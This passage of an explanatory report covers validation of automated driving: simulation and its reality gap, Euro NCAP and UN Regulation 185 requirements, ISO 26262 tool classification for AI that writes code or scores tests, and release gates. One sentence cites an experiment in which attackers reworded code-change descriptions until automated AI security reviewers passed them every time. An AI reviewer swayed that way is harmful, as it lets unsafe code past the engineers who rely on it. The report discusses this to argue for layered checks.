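Abbaspour and colleagues describe how teams divide the overall acceptance criterion into validation targets for classes of scenario. Suppose the criterion is one event per million km and the team allows a tenth of that for cut-ins. If a cut-in happens every 100 km, the system is allowed to fail in one out of every 100,000 cut-ins. By the zero-failure rule, the team needs 300,000 cut-ins without a failure. Encountering that many on the road would take 30 million km, but a simulator can run the cut-ins in parallel.

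This works only if the simulated cut-ins have the same mix of easy and hard cases as real ones. A catalogue built to find faults usually lacks that mix, and no catalogue can include a hazard nobody has thought of or recorded.

The simulated road users matter as much as the catalogue. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated driver followed a car that braked. With the default settings of a common driver model, the simulated driver kept such large gaps that there were no collisions. The researchers had to add drivers ranging from timid to aggressive to get realistic risk.

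In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), the standard pedestrian in the CARLA simulator often crossed even when the car was only six seconds away, and mostly walked straight on without reacting to it. Testers who use this pedestrian could blame the car for collisions that a real person would have avoided, whereas tests with the cautious driver could hide a braking fault.

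### What each kind of test can find

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) gives the usual order of testing as simulation, then a private track, then public roads. Several methods mix real and simulated parts:

| Method | What is real | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | The sensor data | Whether a new version misses objects in old scenes | What would have happened if the car had acted differently |
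| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Poor decisions across many scenarios | Faults that come from real sensors, brakes or computers |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The car's computer | Late results, overload and lost messages | Whether the simulated inputs resemble the road |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The car | How the car responds to commands | Perception errors, if the sensor data is simulated |
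| Track test | The car, its sensors and the road surface | Whether it stops for a known target | How it copes with the variety of real traffic |
| Supervised road test | Everything | Unexpected situations and common false alarms | The rate of very rare events |

Replaying recorded drives takes fewer resources than any other way of comparing two versions of a detector, provided that people or AI tools have labelled the recordings correctly. Replay is much weaker evidence about braking. If the new version brakes half a second earlier than the old one did, the next images still come from the car that braked later. A closed-loop test avoids this problem because the car's actions change what it sees next.

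On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, the computer that will go into the car runs the release candidate on inputs from a simulator. Engineers can unplug a sensor or overload the processor without endangering anyone, and they can check whether the detector keeps up with the camera. Even so, 92 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues surveyed did not include the car's computer and control software in the set-up.

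When the safety driver takes over during a supervised road test, the team doesn't learn whether the car would have braked in time. They can reconstruct the scene in a simulator, but the answer then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme, publishes voluntary safety ratings for new cars. A rating does not give permission to sell a car, but a good score is valuable to the manufacturer. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) lists the four parts of the rating introduced this year: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety.

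When tests are fixed, carmakers have an incentive to tune cars for them. If they know that a pedestrian test will run at 40 and 50 km/h, they don't have to check 45. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, a Euro NCAP official says testers can now choose any speed and configuration within a stated range. Euro NCAP's *Protocol Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) also includes "robustness layers", which vary the conditions of standard tests. But the tests still use artificial targets, and testers measure the track's grip without water.

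Euro NCAP now also checks on public roads whether cars show the right speed limit, and it plans to test more driver-assistance functions there from 2029. According to AVL's *Testing Solutions*, a testing company's guide to the new rules, road validation of speed functions covers up to 2,000 km. By the zero-failure rule, 2,000 km without an error would show only that errors happen less than once in about 670 km. This is useful for misread speed signs, which can be frequent, but it provides almost no evidence about serious collisions.

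Euro NCAP lets manufacturers submit some results from simulation. Under its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), they must first run their simulation in set scenarios and meet acceptance criteria. According to AVL, they also submit a dossier, and Euro NCAP carries out spot checks. The protocol defines "perfect perception" as a condition in which the software treats every object in the sensors' idealised field of view as certain to exist once it has been classified. A simulation run under this condition can test when the car brakes and how quickly it slows, but not whether a learned detector would have found a pedestrian.

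### Measuring the gap

The difference between simulated and real results is called the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues divide the harm it causes into false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, and false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen in reality.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both in tests of one small car. They drove it around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in simulation. In a vehicle-in-the-loop version, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In a mixed-reality version, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

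They compared two driving systems. The modular one used lidar to find obstacles and conventional code to plan a path. The end-to-end one was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. Both completed an easy course every time in every mode, but the harder tests gave these failures:

| Test | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
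| End-to-end system, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

In simulation, the network failed every run on a course it could drive in reality, and completed every run in a room where it failed in reality. A team therefore can't correct this simulator's results by assuming it is always too easy or always too hard.

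There were few runs. If the modular system failed at the same rate in both settings, a split as uneven as 4 failures in 8 runs against 0 in 8 would still happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. A further test makes the explanation more convincing. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in reality and all eight in simulation. The failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

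The simulated car also moved differently. The real car's left turns had a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's were 0.81 metres tighter. On right turns, the radius differed by only 0.16 metres. The researchers suspect that the model was calibrated on right turns. The paper also reports that the simulated car went 30 per cent further than the real one in the same three seconds at an average speed 70 per cent lower, which is impossible, so those figures need checking.

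Mixed reality did best, but the experiment used a toy-sized car whose driving software ran on a separate workstation. The experiment shows what can go wrong in a simulator, but not how often it happens with full-size cars.

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulator with a real vehicle that a steering robot put through spins. The greatest angle between the vehicle's heading and its direction of travel was 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation. But the real vehicle turned at no more than 40 degrees per second, while the simulated one reached 208.

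The researchers attribute the difference to speed, since the real vehicle reached only 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one 12.8. They conclude that turning rates transfer from simulation to the real vehicle once they are divided by speed. But dividing the published peak turning rates by the peak speeds gives about 7 degrees per metre in reality and 16 in simulation, so the simulated figure is still more than twice the real one. This is a rough check because the peaks may not have occurred at the same moment. Still, a reviewer who saw only the matching angles would have trusted the simulator too much.

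Most studies do not compare the results an approval gate would use. In the survey of 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or the output of perception software, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Eight of those 34 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. The survey left out industrial reports, so carmakers may have better unpublished comparisons.

### How a simulator earns credibility

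Teams usually validate a simulator by running the same scenarios on a track and comparing the quantities that matter for the claim. For emergency braking, these could be the moment when braking starts and the speed at impact. The team should set the permitted difference in advance. It should also keep some track tests out of the simulator's tuning, just as it keeps test images out of training.

Simulated stopping distances can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong. If the simulated car always stops exactly 2 metres earlier than the real one, some runs that would end in a real collision will count as passes. The team needs to know the size of the error and subtract it from the simulated safety margin. For example, if earlier comparisons found simulated stopping distances up to 1.5 metres too short, a run in which the simulated car stops 1 metre before a pedestrian should not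 count as a pass.

The comparison also supports the simulator only under conditions similar to those tested. Tests at 20 to 50 km/h on a dry track provide little reason to trust a simulation of 80 km/h in the rain. A simulator combines many models, including models of tyres, brakes, cameras and traffic. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines five frameworks for judging credibility, including the European Union's rules for automated vehicles, and finds that all five were designed for single models. How to judge a whole simulator from the credibility of its parts remains an open problem. The EU rules are also general and qualitative, although the JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on applying them.

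According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), UN Regulations 152, 157 and 171 already accept simulation if physical tests at the same facility validate the virtual results. Regulation 171, which applies to driver assistance, has separate annexes on physical tests and on the credibility of simulation tools. The paper's platform puts a real car among virtual road users, but its developers are still working on a numerical measure of how closely it matches reality.

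### What UN Regulation 185 requires

Regulation 185 will apply to automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and not to driver assistance. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating governments on 30 July. It will become binding at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those governments object.

The draft does not specify a number of test kilometres. Its rules on scenarios, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, require manufacturers to explain how they chose scenarios for the operational design domain and its boundaries, and to set metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence". That goes further than the paragraphs it quotes,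 which include real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence.

The clearest account of the requirements for simulators comes from a parallel global technical regulation that the same UN working party drafted. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulation engineer Elliot London, lists what manufacturers must document: the range of uses for which each simulation toolchain is valid, its assumptions and limits, the sources of uncertainty, and estimates of numerical error. They must also explain any differences between simulated and real results. An amendment in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), dated 10 June, spells out the duty to document each toolchain's scope and limitations. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers simulation credibility for both regulations.

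Neither London nor the draft guidance gives a minimum accuracy for simulations. London, whose employer rFpro sells a driving simulator, explains that a simulation's quality must be proportionate to the risk, and that results depend too much on configuration for tools to be compared easily. This flexibility is reasonable, because a test of braking logic does not need photorealistic rain, but it leaves assessors to judge whether a stated error is small enough.

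Governments are considering similar rules for other vehicle regulations. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to base them on the automated-driving regulation, according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). In the autumn, GlobalAutoRegs still listed credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. Participants have proposed another workshop in January. Without an agreed margin, two authorities could reach different decisions about the same simulation, for example one in which a vehicle stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian but the error is up to 1.5 metres.

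## What checks apply when AI writes the control code or scores the tests?

Engineers also use AI tools that never run in the car. These tools can write embedded code, draft hazard analyses, generate test scenarios, and label or score recordings of test drives. Their mistakes can still cause a crash by putting an error into the product or failing to catch an existing one. Compilers and test programs carry the same risk, so ISO 26262 has long had rules for classifying tools.

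### Tool confidence levels

Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, a guide published by the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains the two ratings. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) is the team's confidence that something will prevent or catch the wrong output. It is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

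| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Needed |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |

To qualify a tool, a team can use the tool's record in similar projects, an evaluation of how its maker developed it, tests of the tool itself, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard. The choice depends on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the product.

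A tool's rating depends on how the team uses it. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, give the example of a defective compiler. A test will very likely reveal the defect if it damages the product's code, but if it damages the test program, the test may pass a faulty product.

In a chain of 37 tools analysed under the standard's 2011 edition, 11 needed qualification. After the company added checks, many as simple as reading a log file, only one still did. A team can therefore often avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output better.

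### Brake code and test drives

Suppose a language model drafts brake-control code. The impact is TI2, because an error in the code could end up in the car. Engineers then compare every function with its requirement, run static analysis (which examines code without running it), and run tests that someone else derived from the requirements. If the team can justify high confidence that these steps catch the model's errors, the rating is TD1 and the result is TCL1. The model could then draft ASIL D code without tool qualification.

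Confidence in the checking process needs evidence, and one way to get it is to plant errors in the code and count how many the process catches. If it catches all of 300 planted errors, the zero-failure rule implies that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of similar errors. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model makes, which may differ from those people typically make.

Suppose a model alone decides whether recorded test drives pass. This is also TI2, because a wrong pass leaves a fault undetected. Nobody reviews the drives again, so the detection rating is TD3 and the result is TCL3. Conventional test software can also be rated TCL3. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, part of the manual for the testing tool Reactis, gives Reactis a general rating of TCL3.

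Qualifying the scoring model would be difficult. A record of past use counts only if the model was used for the same purpose under similar conditions, and it loses much of its value when the vendor replaces the model. Vendors of general-purpose models are unlikely to have followed a vehicle safety standard. Testing the model is the most practical option, but to show that it wrongly passes no more than one failed drive in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 confirmed failures, and the model has to catch them all. If one drive in 100 fails, engineers would have to review about 300,000 drives. They could stage failures on a track or in a simulator, but the model may recognise those more easily than real ones.

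### The gap in the standards

ISO/PAS 8800 is of little help here because ISO excluded specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods from it. The closest work is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI that is not limited to cars. The German standards body DIN's project entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, includes in its scope AI used to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions".

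ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a slide deck from a June workshop on Linux in safety applications, points to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in a specification it still lists as a draft. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains application examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Until this work is finished, a carmaker has to apply the general tool rules to AI and defend its own reasoning.

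### AI-written embedded code

The most detailed recent account of AI-written code at a vehicle supplier comes from AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had models write 822 functions for which they also had AUMOVIO's production code. Each prompt included the function's signature and documentation, the full text of the linked requirements and, where available, a diagram of the intended behaviour.

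They compared the open model Qwen3-32B with Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro. One version of Qwen received AUMOVIO's rules and context in the prompt, and two others also had extra training on the company's code. An automatic checker then counted violations of rules modelled on MISRA and AUTOSAR, two widely used sets of automotive software guidelines. These are the average violations per function:

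| Author of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, extra training | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, extra training without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
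| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Every model scores higher than the engineers in C, but Zinovyeva and colleagues reject this as evidence of better code because their checker only matches text patterns. A function scores better if it tests whether a pointer is valid before using it. An engineer may leave the test out because the calling function has already done it, but the checker cannot detect that and counts a violation. The models add such tests everywhere, which raises their scores without necessarily making the code safer. The extra branches also take up memory and make it harder to work out the longest time the code can take to run.

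The study did not check whether the code compiled, passed tests or met its requirements. In one of the paper's examples, a function must reject engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute. If a model mistakenly wrote 60,000 instead of 6,000, the function could still get a perfect score. The models are also more than a year old, so the counts are a poor guide to current models.

An established analyser gives better evidence than pattern matching. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked several chatbots for checksum algorithms that complied with MISRA C++:2008 and checked the results with the commercial tool PC-lint Plus. The chatbots did not comply reliably, but each corrected a specific violation when Umer pointed it out. This suggests that running the analyser outside the model and feeding its findings back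 is more dependable than asking the model whether it followed the rules.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built such feedback into the development of an adaptive cruise control. Their process combines static checks with test-driven development, in which tests are written before the code. They demonstrated it on only one function, so the results don't give a general error rate.

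### AI-drafted hazard analysis

A mistake in a hazard analysis can do more damage than one in the code, because the analysis determines how strictly engineers check everything else. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 hazardous events from industrial projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified safety engineers had rated the severity, exposure and controllability of each event. Wu and colleagues compared nine language models' ratings with the engineers' ratings on 1,000 of the events.

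The best accuracy for the resulting ASIL was 53 per cent. But many of the events are rated QM, so a model that often assigns QM can score well. Wu and colleagues therefore also used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each rating and weights rare and common ratings equally. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.261 out of 1. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

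The most dangerous mistake is to rate an ASIL hazard as QM. The models did this for 14.9 per cent of ASIL hazards when they answered directly, and for 41.0 per cent when prompted to write out their reasoning first. For hazards rated ASIL C, the highest rating in the collection, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. A reviewer who trusted these ratings more because they came with an explanation would have been misled.

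Of the three ratings, the model did worst on controllability. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h with a vulnerable road user 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose C1, which gives ASIL B, but the model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. The engineers' view that most drivers could react seems reasonable, because even at a steady 40 km/h the car would need three seconds to cover that distance. The model's error would have added expense but not danger, since ASIL D sets stricter requirements than ASIL B.

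Wu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the models are better at describing hazards than at rating them. The models named nearly all the people at risk, but the best score for getting the chain of events right was 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model described a downhill road as a straight one and left out the distance to the car ahead. The slope and the distance both affect whether a driver can avoid a crash.

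The engineers' ratings are not perfect either. Two reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations before a third settled the rest. The two were checking existing ratings, so they would probably have agreed less if they had started from scratch.

These results are a reason for caution with tools such as LASAR, which proposes severity, exposure and controllability ratings to a safety engineer, with reasons. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that safety engineers found LASAR useful in a small case study. Its suggestions can still be wrong, and Wu and colleagues found models weakest at assigning ratings.

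An engineer who reviews an AI draft may also overlook what is missing from it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that such drafts narrow the range of hazards engineers consider, because engineers spend their time checking the listed hazards and doubt their own ideas when the draft does not include them. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of their effort goes into checking the draft, but this figure is not based on measurement.

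If an engineer reads the AI's list of hazards before looking for others, the two together could find fewer than the engineer would alone. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and an engineer working alone finds 80 while the AI finds 50. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, the engineer finds 40 of the 50 that the AI missed, so together they find 90. If the engineer reads the AI's list first and then finds only half of the remaining 50, the total is 75.

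Siddique therefore recommends that people and AI work separately and combine their results, or that the engineer finishes a first analysis before asking the AI to find gaps. Both approaches seem sensible, but they will save little effort because the engineer still has to do a full analysis. Siddique reports that some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent, but a team that achieved this would probably have given up the independent analysis.

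Some developers put safeguards into the AI's instructions. The rules in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) require a model to state its confidence in each hazard, flag every standard it cites so that someone can check it, and never present its analysis as ready for certification. Flagging the references makes invented ones easier to catch. A confidence rating of "high" is of little use until someone has compared such ratings with the model's actual error rate.

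### Scenarios, labels and scores

AI that generates test scenarios can produce impossible ones, such as a pedestrian who appears inside a wall, or leave out needed ones. Testers usually notice an impossible scenario when the test runs, but not a missing one, because the test report looks complete without it. The tool is therefore TI2, and its detection rating depends on whether someone compares the scenarios with a separately written list of hazards and road conditions.

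If one model writes both the code and its tests and misreads a requirement, the faulty code will pass. Software researcher Jan Bosch, with Kazman and colleagues (2026), interviewed 18 senior practitioners about this kind of problem for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, a telecoms architect, said that separate AI systems should write the code and its tests, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work.

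Two AI systems may still make the same mistakes. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, as with the two networks that misread the same handwritten letters.

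Shared errors are especially harmful in labelling. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the car's detector misses 100 of them, or 1 per cent. An AI labeller misses 60 of those 100, perhaps because they are wearing dark clothes at night. The detector then appears to miss only 40 of 9,940 labelled pedestrians, or 0.4 per cent. A team can find such errors by having people label a random sample, plus extra samples from difficult conditions, without seeing the AI's labels.

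The SAFARI study offers some evidence about AI as a judge, although the AI scored written hazard analyses, not driving. Wu and colleagues compared its scores for 180 texts with those of certified engineers and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95, which is good agreement on which texts are better. But the correlation can be high even if the AI's scores are always one point too high. A team that uses AI to score test drives needs to know how many failed drives it marks as passes.

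Teams can check the model's scores with conventional code that calculates the smallest distance to a pedestrian or the speed at impact from the measurements, and fails any drive that breaks a limit. Engineers can also review every drive that the model fails or scores with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it passes. If they check 300 passes and find no mistakes, up to about 1 per cent of all passes, or 100 in 10,000, could still be wrong. Sampling can show that a model is useful for sorting recordings, but a far larger sample is needed to justify relying on the model alone to catch rare, serious failures.

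### Where people approve the work

At AUMOVIO, every change to safety-critical code needs a review, a link to a requirement and a check against coding standards before a developer can commit it. The AI assistant can write and edit functions and run the checker. The developer can also run the checker directly, because Zinovyeva and colleagues do not consider a check reliable if the AI can skip it. They want qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces and recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model version and the checker's reports.

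Nine developers tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. One said the code always met the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The checker was the most-used tool, which Zinovyeva and colleagues emphasise, but it received only four votes, against three each for writing and editing. Developers also ran the checker on code that people had written. The study did not record how much AI code the developers committed or how many errors they caught, so it does not show how well their review worked.

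Tan proposes deciding separately for each piece of work how AI may take part and what makes the result acceptable. Tan tried the method on the design of an aircraft wing spar. In a car project, it might lead to these choices:

| Role of AI | What makes the result acceptable | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the result | It passes a fixed automatic check | Code that converts data between two defined formats |
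| Produces the result | A measured error rate is low enough | Sorting recordings for later review |
| Produces a draft | An authorised engineer accepts it | Brake-control code |
| Gives advice | An engineer produces the result | Controllability ratings |
| None, an established tool does the work | The tool is suitable for the task | Calculating stopping distance from measurements |
| None | The team records why it excluded AI | Release sign-off |

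In the first row, an agent could change code without a person approving each change, but someone must first have approved the check. The second row applies only to a fixed version of the model and to data similar to the data used to measure the error rate.

Tan also requires a plan for unclear results. In the wing-spar project, an AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so the stress criteria went to an engineer instead of passing. A test drive with missing radar data should likewise count as undecided.

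### When there is too much to review

A common objection to AI-written code is that people cannot review it as fast as AI produces it. Bosch and colleagues list this among the known problems of AI-assisted development. For example, if a reviewer can check 200 lines of control code an hour, a team that writes 1,000 lines a day needs five hours of review a day. If AI raises the team's output to 10,000 lines a day, the team needs 50 hours of review a day, or more than six full-time reviewers.

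If the team instead has its existing reviewers read faster, the tool classification changes. The brake-code model was TCL1 only because the team had high confidence that review and testing would catch its errors. If that confidence drops to medium, the model becomes TCL2 and needs qualification.

Making reviewers more careful solves only part of the problem. Tan cites research showing that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training alone does not prevent it. Tan also cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was correct. AI reviewers can also be misled. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which the description of a code change swayed automated security reviewers, and attackers who kept rewording the description got past them in every case tested.

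The reply to the objection is that machines can do much of the checking before a person reads anything. For the function that rejects engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, a team could run the checks in this order:

| Check | Example of what it finds | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, including MISRA rules | Use of an invalid pointer | An upper limit of 60,000 |
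| Tests at 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001 | The wrong limit | An error at a value nobody tested |
| Formal proof | Any input for which the code breaks its specification | A mistake in the specification |
| Human review | A limit that makes no sense for this engine | A detail that a tired reader overlooks |

Formal proof is the strongest way to check large volumes of generated code, because it covers every possible input and a computer can repeat it after each change. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a system for industrial controllers that combined extra training with repeated verification and raised the success rate of code generation from 47 to 72 per cent. More than a quarter of the attempts still failed. These failures are less dangerous if the checks reject them than if they reach a reviewer, who might mistake them for finished work.

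Someone still has to decide which rules the code must be proved to follow. A program that never brakes satisfies the rule "brake pressure must never exceed the limit". The engine-speed function could be proved to enforce its lower limit of 800 and still report a fault at every start, because a starter motor turns an engine much more slowly than that. Tan notes that approving a specification does not prove it right. But a specification is often much shorter than the code, so reviewers have time to read it properly.

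The proof software also needs a tool classification, because a wrong "no violations found" result would let an error through. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) reports qualifying its verification tool by running it on a set of test cases. Qualification is easier to justify for a proof tool than for a language model, because a team can keep the same version of the proof tool for years and use it on all the code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

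## Who inside a company decides on release, and by what criteria?

Part 2 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) makes one person responsible for deciding whether the car can go into production. That person signs a release record that gives the date and the exact versions and configuration of the product. Other people have to examine the work first, and the higher the product's ASIL, the more independent most of them must be of the development team.

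### Reviews, audits and assessments

ISO requires three "confirmation measures": an audit of the process, an assessment of the product, and confirmation reviews, in which someone judges whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, provides convincing evidence.

There are four levels of independence:

| Level | Who carries out the examination |
|---|---|
| I0 | Someone other than the author, but the examination is only recommended |
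| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone from outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the department's management, resources and release authority |

The required level depends on the rating and on what is being examined:

| Examination | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
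| Reviews of the safety plan, safety concepts, safety analyses and safety case | None | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Reviews of the test strategy and the validation specification | None | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Audit and assessment | None | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |

Someone from another department must review the hazard analysis, even if every hazard is rated QM, because the analysis determines how strict all the other checks will be. In the emergency-braking example, the team's opinion of the driver was enough to change the rating from ASIL D to ASIL B. At ASIL D, someone from another department has to assess the product, while at ASIL B an assessment is only recommended. Without a review of the hazard analysis, a team that was too optimistic about drivers could avoid the strictest check on its own work.

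None of the levels requires a person from outside the company. Kugler Maag Cie, a consultancy that carries out assessments, says in its guide *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018* that an ASIL D assessor can come from another department or another firm. An assessor from another department does not answer to the project's managers, but still works for a company that wants the launch to succeed.

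### Accept, accept with conditions, or reject

The assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. If acceptance is conditional, the report must list the conditions and the team must meet them. After a rejection, the team must correct the problems and repeat the assessment.

The person responsible for the release then decides, and may approve the product only if there is enough evidence that it is functionally safe. ISO does not set a deadline for meeting an assessor's conditions, so this person should insist that the team meet them before the release. Otherwise, the team could use conditional acceptance to launch on time with a known defect.

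Known problems also need a decision. The team can close a problem by fixing it and verifying the fix, or by explaining in writing why the risk is not unreasonable. Someone has to review that explanation. The team also has to tell the people responsible for safety, including the assessor, about any problem that is still open.

Assessors can examine only part of the work. Kugler Maag Cie notes that assessors are not product specialists and cannot check software as carefully as the developers' own reviews and tests should. Companies often have trouble managing versions, so an assessor needs to check that the test results belong to the software and calibration data in the release. No qualification scheme exists for assessors, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association ZVEI. Companies rely on an assessor's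 experience and reputation instead.

An assessment under ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a company that uses a learned component also has to decide under ISO 21448 whether the residual risk meets its acceptance criterion.

### Gates from concept to customers

Finding a fundamental flaw just before production is expensive. Kugler Maag Cie therefore recommends three interim assessments for a carmaker developing a new product: after the hazard analysis and safety plan, after the safety concept, and once the control units are in pre-series vehicles. A final assessment then covers the product as the factory will build it. If the team only adapts an existing product's calibration to a new vehicle, the final assessment is enough.

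For a pedestrian detector and the braking function that uses it, the gates might look like this:

| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | Work stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Hazard analysis, safety plan and acceptance criterion | Project manager, after an independent review | The reviewer finds a missing hazard or a wrong rating |
| Design | Safety concept, monitor design and data requirements | Project and safety managers | A safeguard cannot achieve its safety goal |
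| Learned component | Independent test results for each requirement and group of people | Safety manager | The detector misses its target for a group such as road workers |
| Computer and sensors | Tests on the hardware that will go into the car | Head of hardware | Images arrive late or the computer overheats |
| Test vehicles | Track results, known limits and emergency procedures | Release committee | A known limit has no safeguard |
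| Series production | Safety case, final assessment and a frozen software version | Person responsible for the release | The assessor rejects the product or the versions do not match |
| First customers | Incident reports and a comparison with the predictions | Senior safety board | Incidents are more frequent or severe than predicted |

ISO specifies who decides only for the release for production, so the deciders given for the other gates are examples. Its general rule for moving between phases is that a team may start the next phase with information missing only if this does not cause an unreasonable risk. Someone has to apply that rule, so a company should name a decider for each gate before the project starts.

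### Four gates for the hardware

A detector that worked well on a workstation may fail on the car's own computer. Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, proposes four gates for industrial devices that run AI. Muthu works for Advantech, which makes industrial computers, and based the gates on manufacturers' documentation and earlier research, without new experiments. The paper is not about cars, but the gates suit a driver-assistance computer:

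| Gate | What the team has to show | Example of a reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A: after the board first runs | It starts reliably, and engineers can recover it after a failure | The computer sometimes fails to restart after a drop in voltage |
| B: after connecting the sensors | All inputs and outputs work with realistic data and correct timing | Images reach the detector 100 milliseconds late |
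| C: after installing the model | It runs on the intended processor with stable memory use | The network has switched to a slower processor |
| D: before production | The device passes endurance, power-loss and update tests | An interrupted update disables emergency braking |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. A delay that long would not lower the accuracy score, because the detector would still find every pedestrian. The switch to a slower processor is also easy to miss in a short test, so Muthu wants teams to treat it as a defect even if the device still seems to work.

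The camera can change the results. Muthu cites an experiment in which 14 to 17 per cent of the images got different classifications depending on the mobile device, partly because the devices processed and compressed the images differently. A carmaker that switches cameras should therefore not assume that the old test results still apply.

These gates lack numerical limits and named decision-makers. For example, Gate C requires "acceptable" memory behaviour, which lets a team decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. A car project could instead require that no detection take longer than 50 milliseconds during a three-day test at the highest permitted temperature.

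### From the test track to the public

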